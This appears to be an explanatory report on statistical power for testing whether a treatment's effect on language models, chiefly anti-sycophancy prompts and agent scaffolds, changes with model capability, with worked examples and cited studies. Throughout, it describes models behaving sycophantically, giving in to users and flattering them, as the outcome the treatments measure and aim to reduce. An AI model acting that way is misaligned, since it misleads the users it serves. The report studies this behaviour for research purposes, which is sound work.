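# Statistical power for testing whether an effect depends on model capability

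## What it means for an effect to depend on model capability

Researchers often apply one treatment to several language models and ask whether it works better or worse on the more capable ones. The treatment may be a prompt, a training method or a scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps). The effect is capability-dependent if its size changes with the model's capability. Showing this takes far more models than showing that the treatment works on average.

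In an example with invented figures, a researcher tests a prompt meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The researcher tries it on a model ladder, which is a set of models ordered by capability or size, with the same measurements for each. Each of the twelve models in this ladder goes through 400 test conversations without the prompt (the control) and the same 400 with it (the treatment), and the researcher counts the share in which the model gives in to the user. Each model also has a score on a capability index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. This score has its own error.

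| Model | Capability score | Sycophantic without the prompt | Sycophantic with the prompt | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 62% | 31% | 31 |
| B | 105 | 44% | 28% | 16 |
| C | 110 | 66% | 38% | 28 |
| D | 115 | 41% | 22% | 19 |
| E | 120 | 58% | 25% | 33 |
| F | 125 | 47% | 35% | 12 |
| G | 130 | 55% | 31% | 24 |
| H | 135 | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| I | 140 | 60% | 33% | 27 |
| J | 145 | 36% | 22% | 14 |
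| K | 150 | 43% | 35% | 8 |
| L | 155 | 51% | 32% | 19 |

Two numbers per model summarize the 9,600 conversations: a capability score and an effect. The effect is the rate without the prompt minus the rate with it, so a positive number means the prompt helped. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) subtract in the opposite order in *SyPS*, which tests an anti-sycophancy instruction on nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is the usual measure of its size). Their effect is the score with the instruction minus the score under a neutral wording, so a helpful instruction has a negative effect. Either convention works if it is the same for every model.

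In *FIGS* (September 2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues ran eight current models through 390 simulated conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, once with a baseline system prompt and once with a prompt that told the model to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight models, by between 24.3 points for GPT-6 Astra (27.4% to 3.1%) and 57.0 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash (64.4% to 7.4%). In a separate set of 110 conversations, the accuracy prompt also made all eight models more often ignore or misrepresent what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. The prompt has a separate average effect on each outcome, and each effect could change with capability differently.

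### Two questions about the same plot

In a plot of the twelve invented models, with capability on the horizontal axis and the effect on the vertical axis, one question is whether the dots lie above zero on average. The average effect, or main effect, is the difference between treatment and control averaged over the models. Here it is 20 points. Another twelve models would have given a somewhat different average, and the standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. For an average, it equals the standard deviation of the effects (8.5 points) divided by the square root of the number of models, or 2.5 points.

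The estimate therefore lies eight standard errors from zero. By the usual convention, a result is significant if a true value of zero would produce an estimate at least this far from zero less than 5% of the time. With twelve models, the threshold is about 2.2 standard errors, so the result for this prompt is easily significant.

The other question is whether the effect changes with capability. Statisticians call such a change an interaction, and they call the variable that the effect's size depends on, here capability, the moderator. The slope, β, is the change in the effect per unit of capability. The best-fitting straight line through the twelve dots has a slope of about −0.23, so the prompt's effect shrinks by about 2.3 points for every 10 points of capability. The line falls from about 26 points at model A to about 14 at model L.

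The twelve data points settle the first question but leave open whether the prompt's effect depends on capability. The estimated slope suggests that the prompt works only about half as well on the strongest model as on the weakest, which would be an important finding. But the slope's standard error is 1.3 points per 10 points of capability, so the estimate is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. If the true slope were zero, an estimate at least this steep in either direction would occur about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 0.7 per 10 points of capability. At the lower end, the prompt would barely work on the strongest model, and at the upper end it would work slightly better there than on the weakest.

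The non-significant slope is very weak evidence that the prompt works equally well on all models, because the test could easily miss a real slope. A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect is real and of a stated size. Suppose the prompt loses 2 points of effect for every 10 points of capability, or 11 points over the whole ladder. With as much scatter as in the table, a study of twelve models would find a significant slope only about 28% of the time, but it would detect an average effect of 11 points about 98% of the time. As a rule of thumb, an interaction needs four times the sample that an average effect of the same size needs.

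An average effect across models doesn't show whether the effect depends on capability. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured how agreement changed in 106 models when a user replaced the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" with the tag question "Luna is the better choice, right?" The tag question lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average, but in five of six model families the oldest releases agreed with it as much as or more than with the neutral question, while the newest agreed less. Among OpenAI's GPT models, the effect ranged from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for the most recent model tested. Within families, the rank correlation between release order and the effect was −0.50. When the neutral question named both options, the average effect shrank to −1.4 points, but 14 models still agreed significantly less with the tag question and 12 agreed significantly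 more.

The moderator in that study is the release date. Newer models are usually more capable, but Parikh says the data cannot separate release date from capability. Some of the change may come from how developers train newer models rather than from capability.

### The equation

The example fits into one line, which describes the measured effect of model number k on a ladder of K models:

effect of model k = average effect + β × (capability of k − mean capability) + between-model variation + sampling error

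Subtracting the mean capability is a convenience that makes the first term the effect at the middle of the ladder. Without the subtraction, that term would be the effect on a model with a capability score of zero, which the ladder doesn't include. For model A, the fitted line gives 20 − 0.23 × (100 − 127.5), or about 26 points. The measured effect was 31. The remaining 5 points come from the last two terms, but we can't tell from a single measurement how much each contributes.

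Sampling error comes from using a finite number of prompts or runs, and its typical size is s. For a model whose rate falls from 50% to 30%, with 400 conversations in each condition, s is about 3.4 points if the two runs are independent. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran their test on three models, the sycophancy rates moved by a similar amount, 3 to 5 points. Huang and colleagues estimated their sampling error by resampling the test items with replacement 1,000 times and recomputing the effect each time. They kept all the wordings of an item together because the effect is a difference between two answers to the same situation.

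Between-model variation is the variation that would remain if every model had answered an unlimited number of prompts. Two models of equal capability may respond differently to the same treatment because their developers trained them on different data and towards different goals. The standard deviation of these true differences is τ. In the invented example, the dots scatter around the line by 7.9 points. Variances add, so τ is the square root of 7.9² − 3.4², or about 7 points. Using more prompts per model would reduce s but would not change τ.

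*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) shows how much an instruction's effect can differ between models. Bhalla and Gligorić gave six models debate questions preceded by an instruction that included the words "Do not be sycophantic". The instruction removed part of the sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 but made it worse in Llama 4 Scout. The six models also differ in capability, so some of this spread could be slope, but it is very hard to tell with only six models.

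### Behaviour that changes, and treatments that change

An effect depends on capability if its size changes as models improve, whether or not the behaviour itself becomes more or less common. Suppose that sycophancy without the prompt rises from 30% in the weakest model to 60% in the strongest, while sycophancy with the prompt rises from 10% to 40%. Sycophancy becomes much more common, but the prompt reduces it by 20 points at both ends, so β is zero and there is no interaction in the sense used here. Now suppose that the rate without the prompt is 50% in every model, while the rate with the prompt rises from 24% in the weakest to 36% in the strongest. This is an interaction, because the prompt's effect shrinks by almost half, from 26 points to 14.

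*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measured both a trend in behaviour and the effect of a treatment. On opinion questions with no correct answer, Google's PaLM models became more sycophantic with size, by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by a further 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. The treatment was a short round of extra training on examples in which the truth of a claim has nothing to do with the user's opinion, and its effect showed no clear order by size. It cut sycophancy by 8.8% in the 8-billion-parameter model, by 4.7% and 10.0% in two models with 62 billion parameters, and by an amount between 4.7% and 8.8% in the 540-billion-parameter model. The smallest and largest drops were therefore in models of the same size, which is what one would expect if τ is large and β is small or zero. With only four models, one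 might also see this if β were substantial.

On another task, the treatment's effect did seem to depend on model size. The models had to reject false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, after the user had endorsed them. With the extra training, the three larger models became nearly perfect, while the smallest ended up agreeing with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that the treatment may work only in large enough models, because small models do not reliably distinguish true claims from false ones. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it on this task comes from one model.

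In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), models forecast simulated epidemics in which cases grow exponentially and then fall once a public-health intervention takes hold. The more capable models did worse on these series, although they did better on series that grow linearly. This finding describes how behaviour changes with capability. Testing for an interaction of the kind studied here would require adding a treatment, such as a prompt that warns of possible reversals, and measuring whether it helps the stronger models more or less than the weaker ones.

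### Where the word "ladder" comes from

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used "model ladder" to mean a set of small models trained to predict the performance of larger ones. Their ladder had sixteen models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths for each size. They used it to predict the accuracy of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. On four of eight benchmarks, the predictions were within 2 points of the actual accuracy for both models. Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used for the two larger models.

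All sixteen models had the same architecture and the same mix of training data, so any change along the ladder came from size or length of training. This report uses "ladder" more broadly, for any set of models that a researcher can order by capability, from any developer, including models whose training is secret. Most studies of current models have to use this looser kind of ladder because few researchers can train their own models. Models on such a ladder differ in much besides capability, as with the release dates in Parikh's study.

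### Why safety research asks

Safety researchers can only test existing models, but many of their concerns are about future ones. A mitigation that works today may weaken as models improve, and a harmful influence, such as pressure from an insistent user, may grow stronger. If a mitigation's effect is known to be stable as capability increases, a laboratory can develop it on small, cheap models and expect it to work on more capable ones, at least within the range tested. If the effect shrinks, the laboratory has to test the mitigation again on each new model and should probably already be looking for a replacement.

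The evidence behind recommendations can seldom distinguish these situations. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Don't Tell* that models give less sycophantic answers if they first turn the user's statement into a question, and that this works better than telling them not to be sycophantic. Their careful experiment used matched prompts and a control that kept the form of the instructions without the mitigation. The UK AI Security Institute's plain-language account of the study, also titled *Ask Don't Tell*, suggests that developers add a line such as "rephrase the user's input as a question before responding" to the system prompt.

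The study covered GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two newer models were less sycophantic overall than GPT-4o, which is again a fact about behaviour. The study provides good evidence about the average effect of the rephrasing on these three models. But a developer who adds the line to a much stronger model also assumes that β is close to zero, or at least not strongly negative, and results from three models provide almost no evidence on whether that is true.

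## Why an interaction needs four times the sample, and sometimes sixteen

The rule that an interaction needs four times the sample is easiest to derive with two levels of capability. Suppose a researcher tests the anti-sycophancy prompt on one weaker and one stronger model, with N conversations divided equally among four cells: each model with and without the prompt. This is a balanced two-by-two design. The sample consists of conversations, not models, so the result holds only for these two models.

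### Averaging two effects and subtracting them

Let σ be the standard deviation of single outcomes within a cell. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model gives in to the user, σ is about 50 percentage points when the rate is near one half. Each cell has N/4 conversations, so the variance of its mean (the square of the standard error) is σ² divided by N/4. Variances add when we subtract one independent estimate from another, just as they do when we add the two. This gives three lines:

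variance of the effect on one model = σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) = 8σ²/N

variance of the average of the two effects = (8σ²/N + 8σ²/N)/4 = 4σ²/N

variance of the difference between the two effects = 8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

Taking square roots gives a standard error of 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the difference. The average has the smaller error because it is half the sum of the two effects, and halving the sum also halves its error, whereas the difference is not halved. With 1,600 conversations, the standard errors are 2.5 points for the average effect and 5 points for the difference.

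Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the researcher needs four times as many conversations, or 6,400, to reduce the standard error of the difference to 2.5 points. This factor of four applies when the difference between the two effects is as large as the average effect.

The multiplier applies to the sample size needed to give both tests the same power. People sometimes shorten this to "an interaction needs four times the power", but power is a probability, so no test can have four times the power of one with 80%.

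The doubling also occurs when every model goes through both conditions, as in the invented example with twelve models. With v as the standard deviation of the effects on single models, the standard error is v/√K for the average and 2v/√K for the difference between the weaker half and the stronger half. In the example, the prompt reduces sycophancy by 23.2 points on average in the six weaker models and by 16.8 points in the six stronger ones. The 6.3-point difference has a standard error of 4.8 points, about twice the 2.5 points of the overall average. (Fitting a slope uses the data better than splitting the ladder, and the factor for an evenly spaced ladder is a matter for "How widely the models must differ in capability".)

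### Sixteen, four or one

The factor of sixteen comes from statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He assumed that an interaction is typically half as large as the average effect. An estimate half as large with a standard error twice as large is a quarter as many standard errors from zero. Making up for that takes 4², or 16, times the sample.

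Gelman explained the number in a 2023 post that compared three pairs of effects, each with an average of 20. The table below applies these pairs to the two models. In a large sample, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to have 80% power, the true value must lie 2.8 standard errors from zero. An average effect of 20 points therefore requires a standard error of about 7.1 points, which takes 196 conversations if σ is 50.

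| Effects on the two models (points) | Average effect | Difference | Conversations for the average effect | Conversations for the difference | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 196 | 3,136 | 16 |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 196 | 784 | 4 |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | 196 | 196 | 1 |

In general, if the effects on the two models are a and b, the factor is ((a + b)/(a − b))², which covers all three rows. A commenter on Gelman's 2018 post traces the unsquared ratio to the psychologist Robert Abelson. If the prompt works half as well on one model as on the other, the factor is 9. If the effects are 18 and 22 points, it is 100. The factor has no upper limit, because two effects can be arbitrarily close without being equal.

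The 2023 post contains two slips that may confuse anyone who checks the argument. Its third step gives the ratio of effect to standard error as four times higher for the interaction than for the main effect, but it is a quarter as large (0.7 against 2.8 in the first row of the table). For effects of 10 and 30, one passage also assigns the fourfold sample to the main effect instead of the interaction. The summary at the end of the post gives both factors correctly.

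### Starting from an effect in one group

Many researchers first show an effect in one group, for example that a prompt works on a small model, and then run a second study to see whether the effect disappears in another, such as a larger model. According to *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025), Simonsohn showed in 2014 that the second study needs four times the total sample of the first if the effect disappears completely. This seems to contradict the last row of Gelman's table, where the factor is 1 for effects of 0 and 40.

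Gelman compares the interaction with the 20-point average effect over both groups, while Simonsohn compares it with the full 40-point effect in the first group. A study of that group alone has two cells and needs 49 conversations to detect the 40-point effect with 80% power. The two-by-two study needs 196 to detect the interaction with the same power, because it has twice as many cells and needs twice as many conversations in each. If the cells stay the same size as in the one-group study, power is only about 51%.

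If the effect shrinks without disappearing, the second study has to be larger still. If it falls by 70%, from 40 points to 12, the difference is 0.7 times the original effect, and the required sample is 4/0.7², or about eight times that of the first study. With effects of 25 and 15 points, the second study needs 25 times the sample of a study that only had to detect the 25-point effect. A researcher who quotes a factor should therefore also state which study's sample it multiplies.

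### Does the factor depend on the coding?

Some people object that the standard error doubles only because of how Gelman sets up the regression. A regression for the two-by-two design has coefficients for the treatment, the group, and the product of the two, which captures the interaction. The researcher must choose numbers to represent "without" and "with", and "weaker" and "stronger". With −½ and +½, the treatment coefficient is the average effect and the interaction coefficient is the difference between the two groups' effects. With −1 and +1, the treatment coefficient is half the average effect and the interaction coefficient is a quarter of the difference.

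Gelman simulated both codings with 1,000 data points and a σ of 10. With −½ and +½, the standard errors were 0.63 for the treatment and 1.26 for the interaction. With −1 and +1, both were 0.31. The second coding removes the twofold difference in standard errors, but it also halves the interaction coefficient relative to the treatment coefficient.

An older convention has the same property. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts that the statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction as half the difference between the two effects. The effect in each group is then the main effect plus or minus the interaction. The table gives the results under all three conventions for effects of 15 and 25 points and a sample of 196 conversations, with standard errors in brackets.

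| Convention | Average effect | Interaction | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole difference (−½, +½) | 20 (7.1) | 10 (14.3) | 2.8 and 0.7 |
| Half the difference (Yates) | 20 (7.1) | 5 (7.1) | 2.8 and 0.7 |
| Regression with −1, +1 | 10 (3.6) | 2.5 (3.6) | 2.8 and 0.7 |

The last column doesn't change, so neither does the power or the required sample.

*Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, contains the most developed version of the objection. It simulates a two-by-two experiment with 40 participants, gives both factors and their interaction a coefficient of 1, and finds about 35% power for each. The simulation is correct, but with factors coded −1 and +1, equal coefficients mean that the treatment has an effect of 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 in one group and 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 in the other. This is the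 same pattern as Gelman's case of effects of 0 and 40, for which he also finds that the interaction needs no larger a sample than the main effect. His argument is based on the possibility that real interactions are smaller than main effects, which the tutorial sets aside at the outset.

In a comment on the 2018 post, Jake Westfall argues that "half the size" should compare coefficients on a common scale, and that an interaction half as large as the main effect on that scale needs four times the sample, not sixteen. Baranger gets the same factor with correlations in *Interaction analyses*, where a main effect of r = 0.25 needs 123 participants and an interaction of r = 0.125 needs about 500. On the common scale, effects of 10 and 30 have an interaction half the size of the main effect, and effects of 15 and 25 have one a quarter of the size. Westfall, Baranger and Gelman therefore agree on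 the sample size for any given pair of effects. Stating the two effects is the simplest way to avoid the confusion.

Coding the groups as 0 and 1 causes a different problem, because the treatment coefficient is then the effect in the group coded 0. Its standard error is 2√2σ/√N, so the standard error of the interaction is only √2 times as large. (The 2023 post has this comparison reversed too.) One reader of the 2018 post simulated a treatment whose effect was two-thirds larger in one sex than in the other. When he swapped the labels for men and women, the power for the "main effect" fell from 70% to 35%, and he suspected a bug. The swap had only changed which sex's effect was being tested, and neither figure was the power for the average effect.

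### How large are interactions?

The factor of sixteen therefore depends on the assumption that the effect varies only moderately between groups. Gelman is thinking of treatments whose effects are fairly stable, and he accepts that some interactions are larger. Baranger's reason to plan for small interactions is that if an effect is important enough to study, it would be surprising to easily find groups in which it is absent or reversed.

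Schweizer and Köppel object that this reasoning leaves out interactions in which the effect changes sign. If a prompt reduces sycophancy by 30 points in one model and increases it by 10 in another, the average effect is a 10-point reduction and the difference between the two effects is 40 points. By the formula, detecting the interaction then takes only a quarter of the sample needed to detect the average effect.

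The required sample depends heavily on the shape of the expected interaction. In *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, Sommet and colleagues (2023) distinguish twelve types. They assume that a typical reversal is as large as a median-sized main effect in psychology, that a typical interaction in which the effect vanishes in one group is half as large as a reversal, and that one in which the effect only weakens is between a fourth and a fifth as large as a reversal. Schweizer and Köppel report that, under these assumptions, 80% power requires 256, 1,024 and 5,575 participants, respectively. Sommet and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate typical interactions, in which case the two larger numbers are too high.

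It is not yet known whether language models follow the same pattern as people. Reversals do occur, as with the instruction that Bhalla and Gligorić tested. In Parikh's study, the effects on OpenAI's models ranged from +4 to −28 points, and the formula gives a factor of about 0.6 for those two extremes. But the accuracy prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tested helped every model, and the formula gives a factor of about 6 for its smallest and largest effects (24.3 and 57.0 points).

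Both calculations make the interaction look easier to detect than it is, because they use the two most extreme models, chosen after the results were known. Effects on two models chosen in advance would usually differ less. The differences may also have little to do with capability. For a mitigation that works on every model and weakens gradually as models improve, four to sixteen times the sample seems a reasonable starting point, and the factor could easily be higher. A researcher with a good reason to expect the effect to reverse can plan for a smaller sample.

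### Why a small study exaggerates

Researchers often choose a sample large enough to detect the average effect and then look for interactions in the same data. Suppose the prompt reduces sycophancy by 15 points in one model and 25 in the other, and the researcher runs 196 conversations. The study has 80% power for the average effect. The 10-point difference between the models has a standard error of 14.3, so it lies 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the chance of a significant result in the right direction is about 10%.

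A significant estimate would also be far from the true difference. With a standard error of 14.3 points, an estimate must be more than 28 points from zero to be significant, and the true difference is 10. If 1,000 researchers ran this study, about 104 would get a significant difference in the right direction, and their estimates would average about 35 points. About four more would get one in the wrong direction. Gelman found the same exaggeration by drawing a million simulated estimates around a true value of 0.7 standard errors. The significant ones averaged 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value.

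Significant estimates exaggerate the true value more when power is lower. By the same calculation, they average about 1.1 times the true value at 80% power, 1.4 times at 50% and 2.4 times at 18%. In the invented example with twelve models, the power to detect a slope of 2 points per 10 points of capability was about 28%, and only an estimate of at least 2.9 would be significant. If researchers publish only the significant slopes, readers will think that effects depend on capability far more than they do.

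An exaggerated estimate can also make the next study too small. A researcher who believes the 35-point difference will calculate that about 260 conversations are enough to confirm it with 80% power. Detecting the real difference of 10 points takes 3,136. For this reason, Baranger warns against basing a sample size on a pilot study.

Sommet and colleagues examined 159 studies from recent articles in influential psychology journals and found a median power of only 0.18 for interactions of a typical size. In simulations with the same number of participants, preregistered one-tailed tests raised power by 21%, and designs in which each participant goes through both conditions of one factor raised it by 75%. A model ladder already uses the second kind of design, since every model answers with and without the treatment.

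Low power also makes it more likely that a significant interaction is a false positive. Schweizer and Köppel analyse this with the positive predictive value, the probability that a significant result reflects a real effect. Suppose researchers test 500 possible interactions, of which 100 are real. At a 5% threshold, tests of the other 400 produce 20 significant results. With 80% power, tests of the real ones produce 80, so four out of five significant results are true. With 10% power, they produce only 10, so two out of three significant results are false.

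Interactions have replicated less often than other effects, which is consistent with low power. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis by Altmejd and colleagues (2019) of 131 attempts to repeat published findings, mostly in psychology. In that analysis, 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. Low power is probably only part of the explanation. Altmejd and colleagues also suggest that when the main effect fails to appear, some researchers search through subgroups and report whichever one gives a significant result.

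### Significant in the weak models, not significant in the strong ones

Researchers often skip the interaction test and instead test the prompt separately on a weaker and a stronger model. Finding a significant effect only on the weaker model doesn't justify their conclusion that the prompt loses its effect as models improve, because they haven't tested the difference between the two effects.

Gelman gave an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005). Two experiments have estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant, with a p-value of 1.2%, while the second is only one standard error from zero. Their difference is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero and chance alone could easily produce it. Gelman and Stern (2006)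 made the argument in a journal article, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

The problem also arises when p-values are far from the threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which nearly everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most researchers would consider strong evidence. The two estimates are 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between them is again only about 1.1 of its own standard errors.

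The shortcut often suggests a difference where none exists. Suppose a prompt works equally well on two models, and the researcher has 80% power to detect its effect on each. The chance that exactly one result is significant is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. At 50% power, it is 50%. A proper test of the difference would give a false positive only 5% of the time. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes the inference as "very common but incorrect".

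Two significant results don't show that the effects are equal, either. A prompt that reduces sycophancy by 40 points in one model and 15 in another, each with a standard error of 5, has a significant effect on both, but the 25-point difference between them is also 3.5 standard errors from zero. Separate tests are enough to show a difference when an effect is significantly positive in one model and significantly negative in another. The difference is then always significant too, at least if the researcher chose the two models before seeing the results.

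*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) applied the same intervention to systems built on two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted the episodes in which a system recovered under only one condition, treatment or control. With GPT-4o mini, 84 episodes recovered only under the treatment and 29 only under the control. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the counts were 46 and 49. The treatment therefore had a clear effect with one model and no significant effect with the other. Many researchers would have stopped there, but the study went on to make the proper comparison, which is between the two effects.

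The study then tested the difference between the two effects, expressing each as the logarithm of the ratio between the two counts ("Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale" discusses the choice between odds and percentage points). The effects were 1.06 (standard error 0.215) and −0.06 (standard error 0.205). The difference is 3.79 standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A second version of the treatment gave a difference of 2.94 standard errors. This is good evidence that the two models respond differently to the treatment, but the study cautions that it doesn't establish why. The models differ in developer and training as well as capability, and more episodes with the same two models couldn't separate these explanations.

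## Why the models, not the prompts, are the sample

A researcher comparing two models can estimate the difference between them as precisely as the budget allows by running more conversations. But a claim about capability also covers models outside the study, so the analysis has to account for variation between models, which only testing more models can average out.

### The two standard errors of a ladder

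Between-model variation (τ) and sampling error (s) both move a model's measured effect off the straight line, and their variances add:

variance of one model's effect around the line = τ² + s²

The average effect is the sum of K such effects divided by K. The sum has a variance of K(τ² + s²), and dividing an estimate by K divides its variance by K²:

variance of the average effect = K(τ² + s²)/K² = (τ² + s²)/K

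standard error of the average effect = √((τ² + s²)/K)

To get the slope, we multiply each model's effect by that model's distance from the mean capability, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances. That last sum equals K·S², where S is the capability spread (the subject of "How widely the models must differ in capability"). Each distance enters the variance squared, so the sum of products has a variance of (τ² + s²)·K·S². Dividing by the square of K·S² gives:

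variance of the slope = (τ² + s²)·K·S²/(K·S²)² = (τ² + s²)/(K·S²)

standard error of the slope = √((τ² + s²)/(K·S²))

In the invented example with twelve models, the dots scatter around the line by 7.9 points and S is 17.3. The standard error of the slope is 7.9/(√12 × 17.3), or 0.13 points per point of capability, which matches the earlier figure of 1.3 per 10 points. The formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the average effect. The earlier figure was 2.5 because it also included the variation in effects explained by capability, which is appropriate if another sample of twelve models could have had different capabilities.

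The number of prompts affects both formulas only through s. Suppose τ is 8 points and s is 3, which is about what 500 conversations per condition give when a rate falls from 50% to 30%. The variance of one model's effect is then 64 + 9 = 73. Unlimited prompts would reduce it to 64, or by about 12%, which would shrink the standard errors by only 6%. Going from twelve models to fourteen would shrink them slightly more, if the capability spread stayed the same.

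The table compares ways of spending more effort, with τ = 8 and S = 17.3 throughout.

| Models | Conversations per model and condition | s (points) | Standard error of the average effect | Standard error of the slope (per 10 points of capability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 125 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 500 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 | unlimited | 0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
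| 24 | 250 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 48 | 125 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Twelve models with 500 conversations, 24 with 250 and 48 with 125 all cost the same number of conversations. Going from 12 models to 48 reduces the standard error of the slope by about 40%, even though the effect on each single model becomes half as precise. (This assumes unrelated models, and models from one family resemble each other; see "Why related models count for less than their number".)

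How much extra prompts help depends on τ. If models of equal capability responded almost identically, with a τ of 2 points, unlimited prompts would reduce the variance by 69%, so adding prompts would be worthwhile. The formulas also assume that sampling errors are independent between models. If all models answer the same prompts, an unusually easy set moves all the effects in the same direction, and adding models can't remove that error from the average effect. But the error shifts the whole line without tilting it much, so it has little effect on the estimated slope.

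### Three claims about a difference between models

Researchers who find that a treatment works better on some models than on others may want to make any of three claims:

- The effect differs among the models they tested.
- The effect varies among models in general, by some typical amount and around some average.
- The effect changes with capability.

An analyst can treat the tested models as fixed to show that they differ. Each model gets its own effect in the regression, and the only random variation comes from the prompts and runs. With enough prompts, even a tiny difference between the models will be statistically significant.

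To draw conclusions about models in general, the analyst has to treat the tested models as a random sample from a larger population of models whose effects have a mean and a standard deviation τ. Researchers don't actually choose models at random, but the calculation shows how much the results would change if they had tested other, similar models instead.

If an effect depends on capability, some of its variation between models follows a trend as capability increases. The effect also varies between models for other reasons, and the trend has to be distinguished from that variation. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this other variation, so a more precise estimate of the trend requires more models or a wider range of capability among them.

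A significant difference among the tested models shows that the effect isn't the same in all models, but it is weak evidence of how much the effect usually varies. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for τ, their standard deviation across models, runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five models, even with unlimited prompts. With 24 models, it runs from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate.

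### What five models can support

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted 139 tasks, drawn from two difficulty levels, three times with each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. In the baseline scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among three roles, and in the third scaffold the model writes a complete plan before acting.

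Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. The main test compared two logistic regressions (regressions for yes-or-no outcomes), one in which each scaffold has the same effect on all models and one in which the effects can differ. The second fitted far better (χ² = 82.95, 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001).

Degrees of freedom count independent comparisons. Three scaffolds give two contrasts with the baseline, and within each contrast five models allow four independent comparisons, for a total of eight degrees of freedom. A straight-line dependence on capability would account for two of them, one per contrast. The other six capture differences between models that don't follow a line, which could produce the whole χ².

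A test of the capability slope in one contrast would have five data points, one per model. Fitting a line uses up two degrees of freedom, one for its height and one for its slope, and leaves three for estimating the scatter. With only three, a slope has to be at least 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with 2.0 in a large sample. Ten times as many runs would make χ² much larger, but would still leave only three degrees of freedom for testing the slope.

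The next table leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault on the provider's side, which affected only the Claude models. The gap is accuracy under the best scaffold minus accuracy under the worst.

| Model | Gap, Level 1 (points) | Gap, Level 2 (points) | Planner-Actor-Rater minus ReAct, Level 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 22.1 |
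| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 1.6 |

The gap shrinks from the smallest Claude model to the largest on the easier tasks, as Starace predicted, but not on the harder ones, where Opus has the largest gap in the study. Starace concludes that the gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve". One counterexample is enough to support that conclusion, and Opus is one. Starace also writes that the gap grows within the Claude family at the harder level, but this claim is much weaker, since the three values are 26, 22 and 28.

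A gap between best and worst can never be negative, so chance alone inflates it. The difference between two named scaffolds doesn't have this problem, and across the three Claude models it follows the order of model size. If we space the models equally, the differences lie almost exactly on a straight line that rises by 4.3 points per step. The slope is 5.0 standard errors from zero (p = 0.13), but three models leave only one degree of freedom, so significance at the 5% level requires 12.7 standard errors.

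Starace's explanation is that model family, not capability tier, determines whether the multi-agent scaffold helps. Its advantage over ReAct averages 23 points for the three Claude models and 4 points for the other two models, and a t test of that difference gives p ≈ 0.01. This p value overstates the evidence because Starace chose the grouping after seeing the results. Even if family made no difference, the Claude models would have the three largest advantages of the five one time in ten.

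Model family is also hard to separate from other factors in this study. Google and OpenAI contribute one model each, so a trait specific to GPT-5.5 looks the same as one shared by all OpenAI models. ReAct also came with different tools (a web browser instead of web search, and no text editor), so the contrast may partly reflect how well each model handles those tools, as Starace acknowledges.

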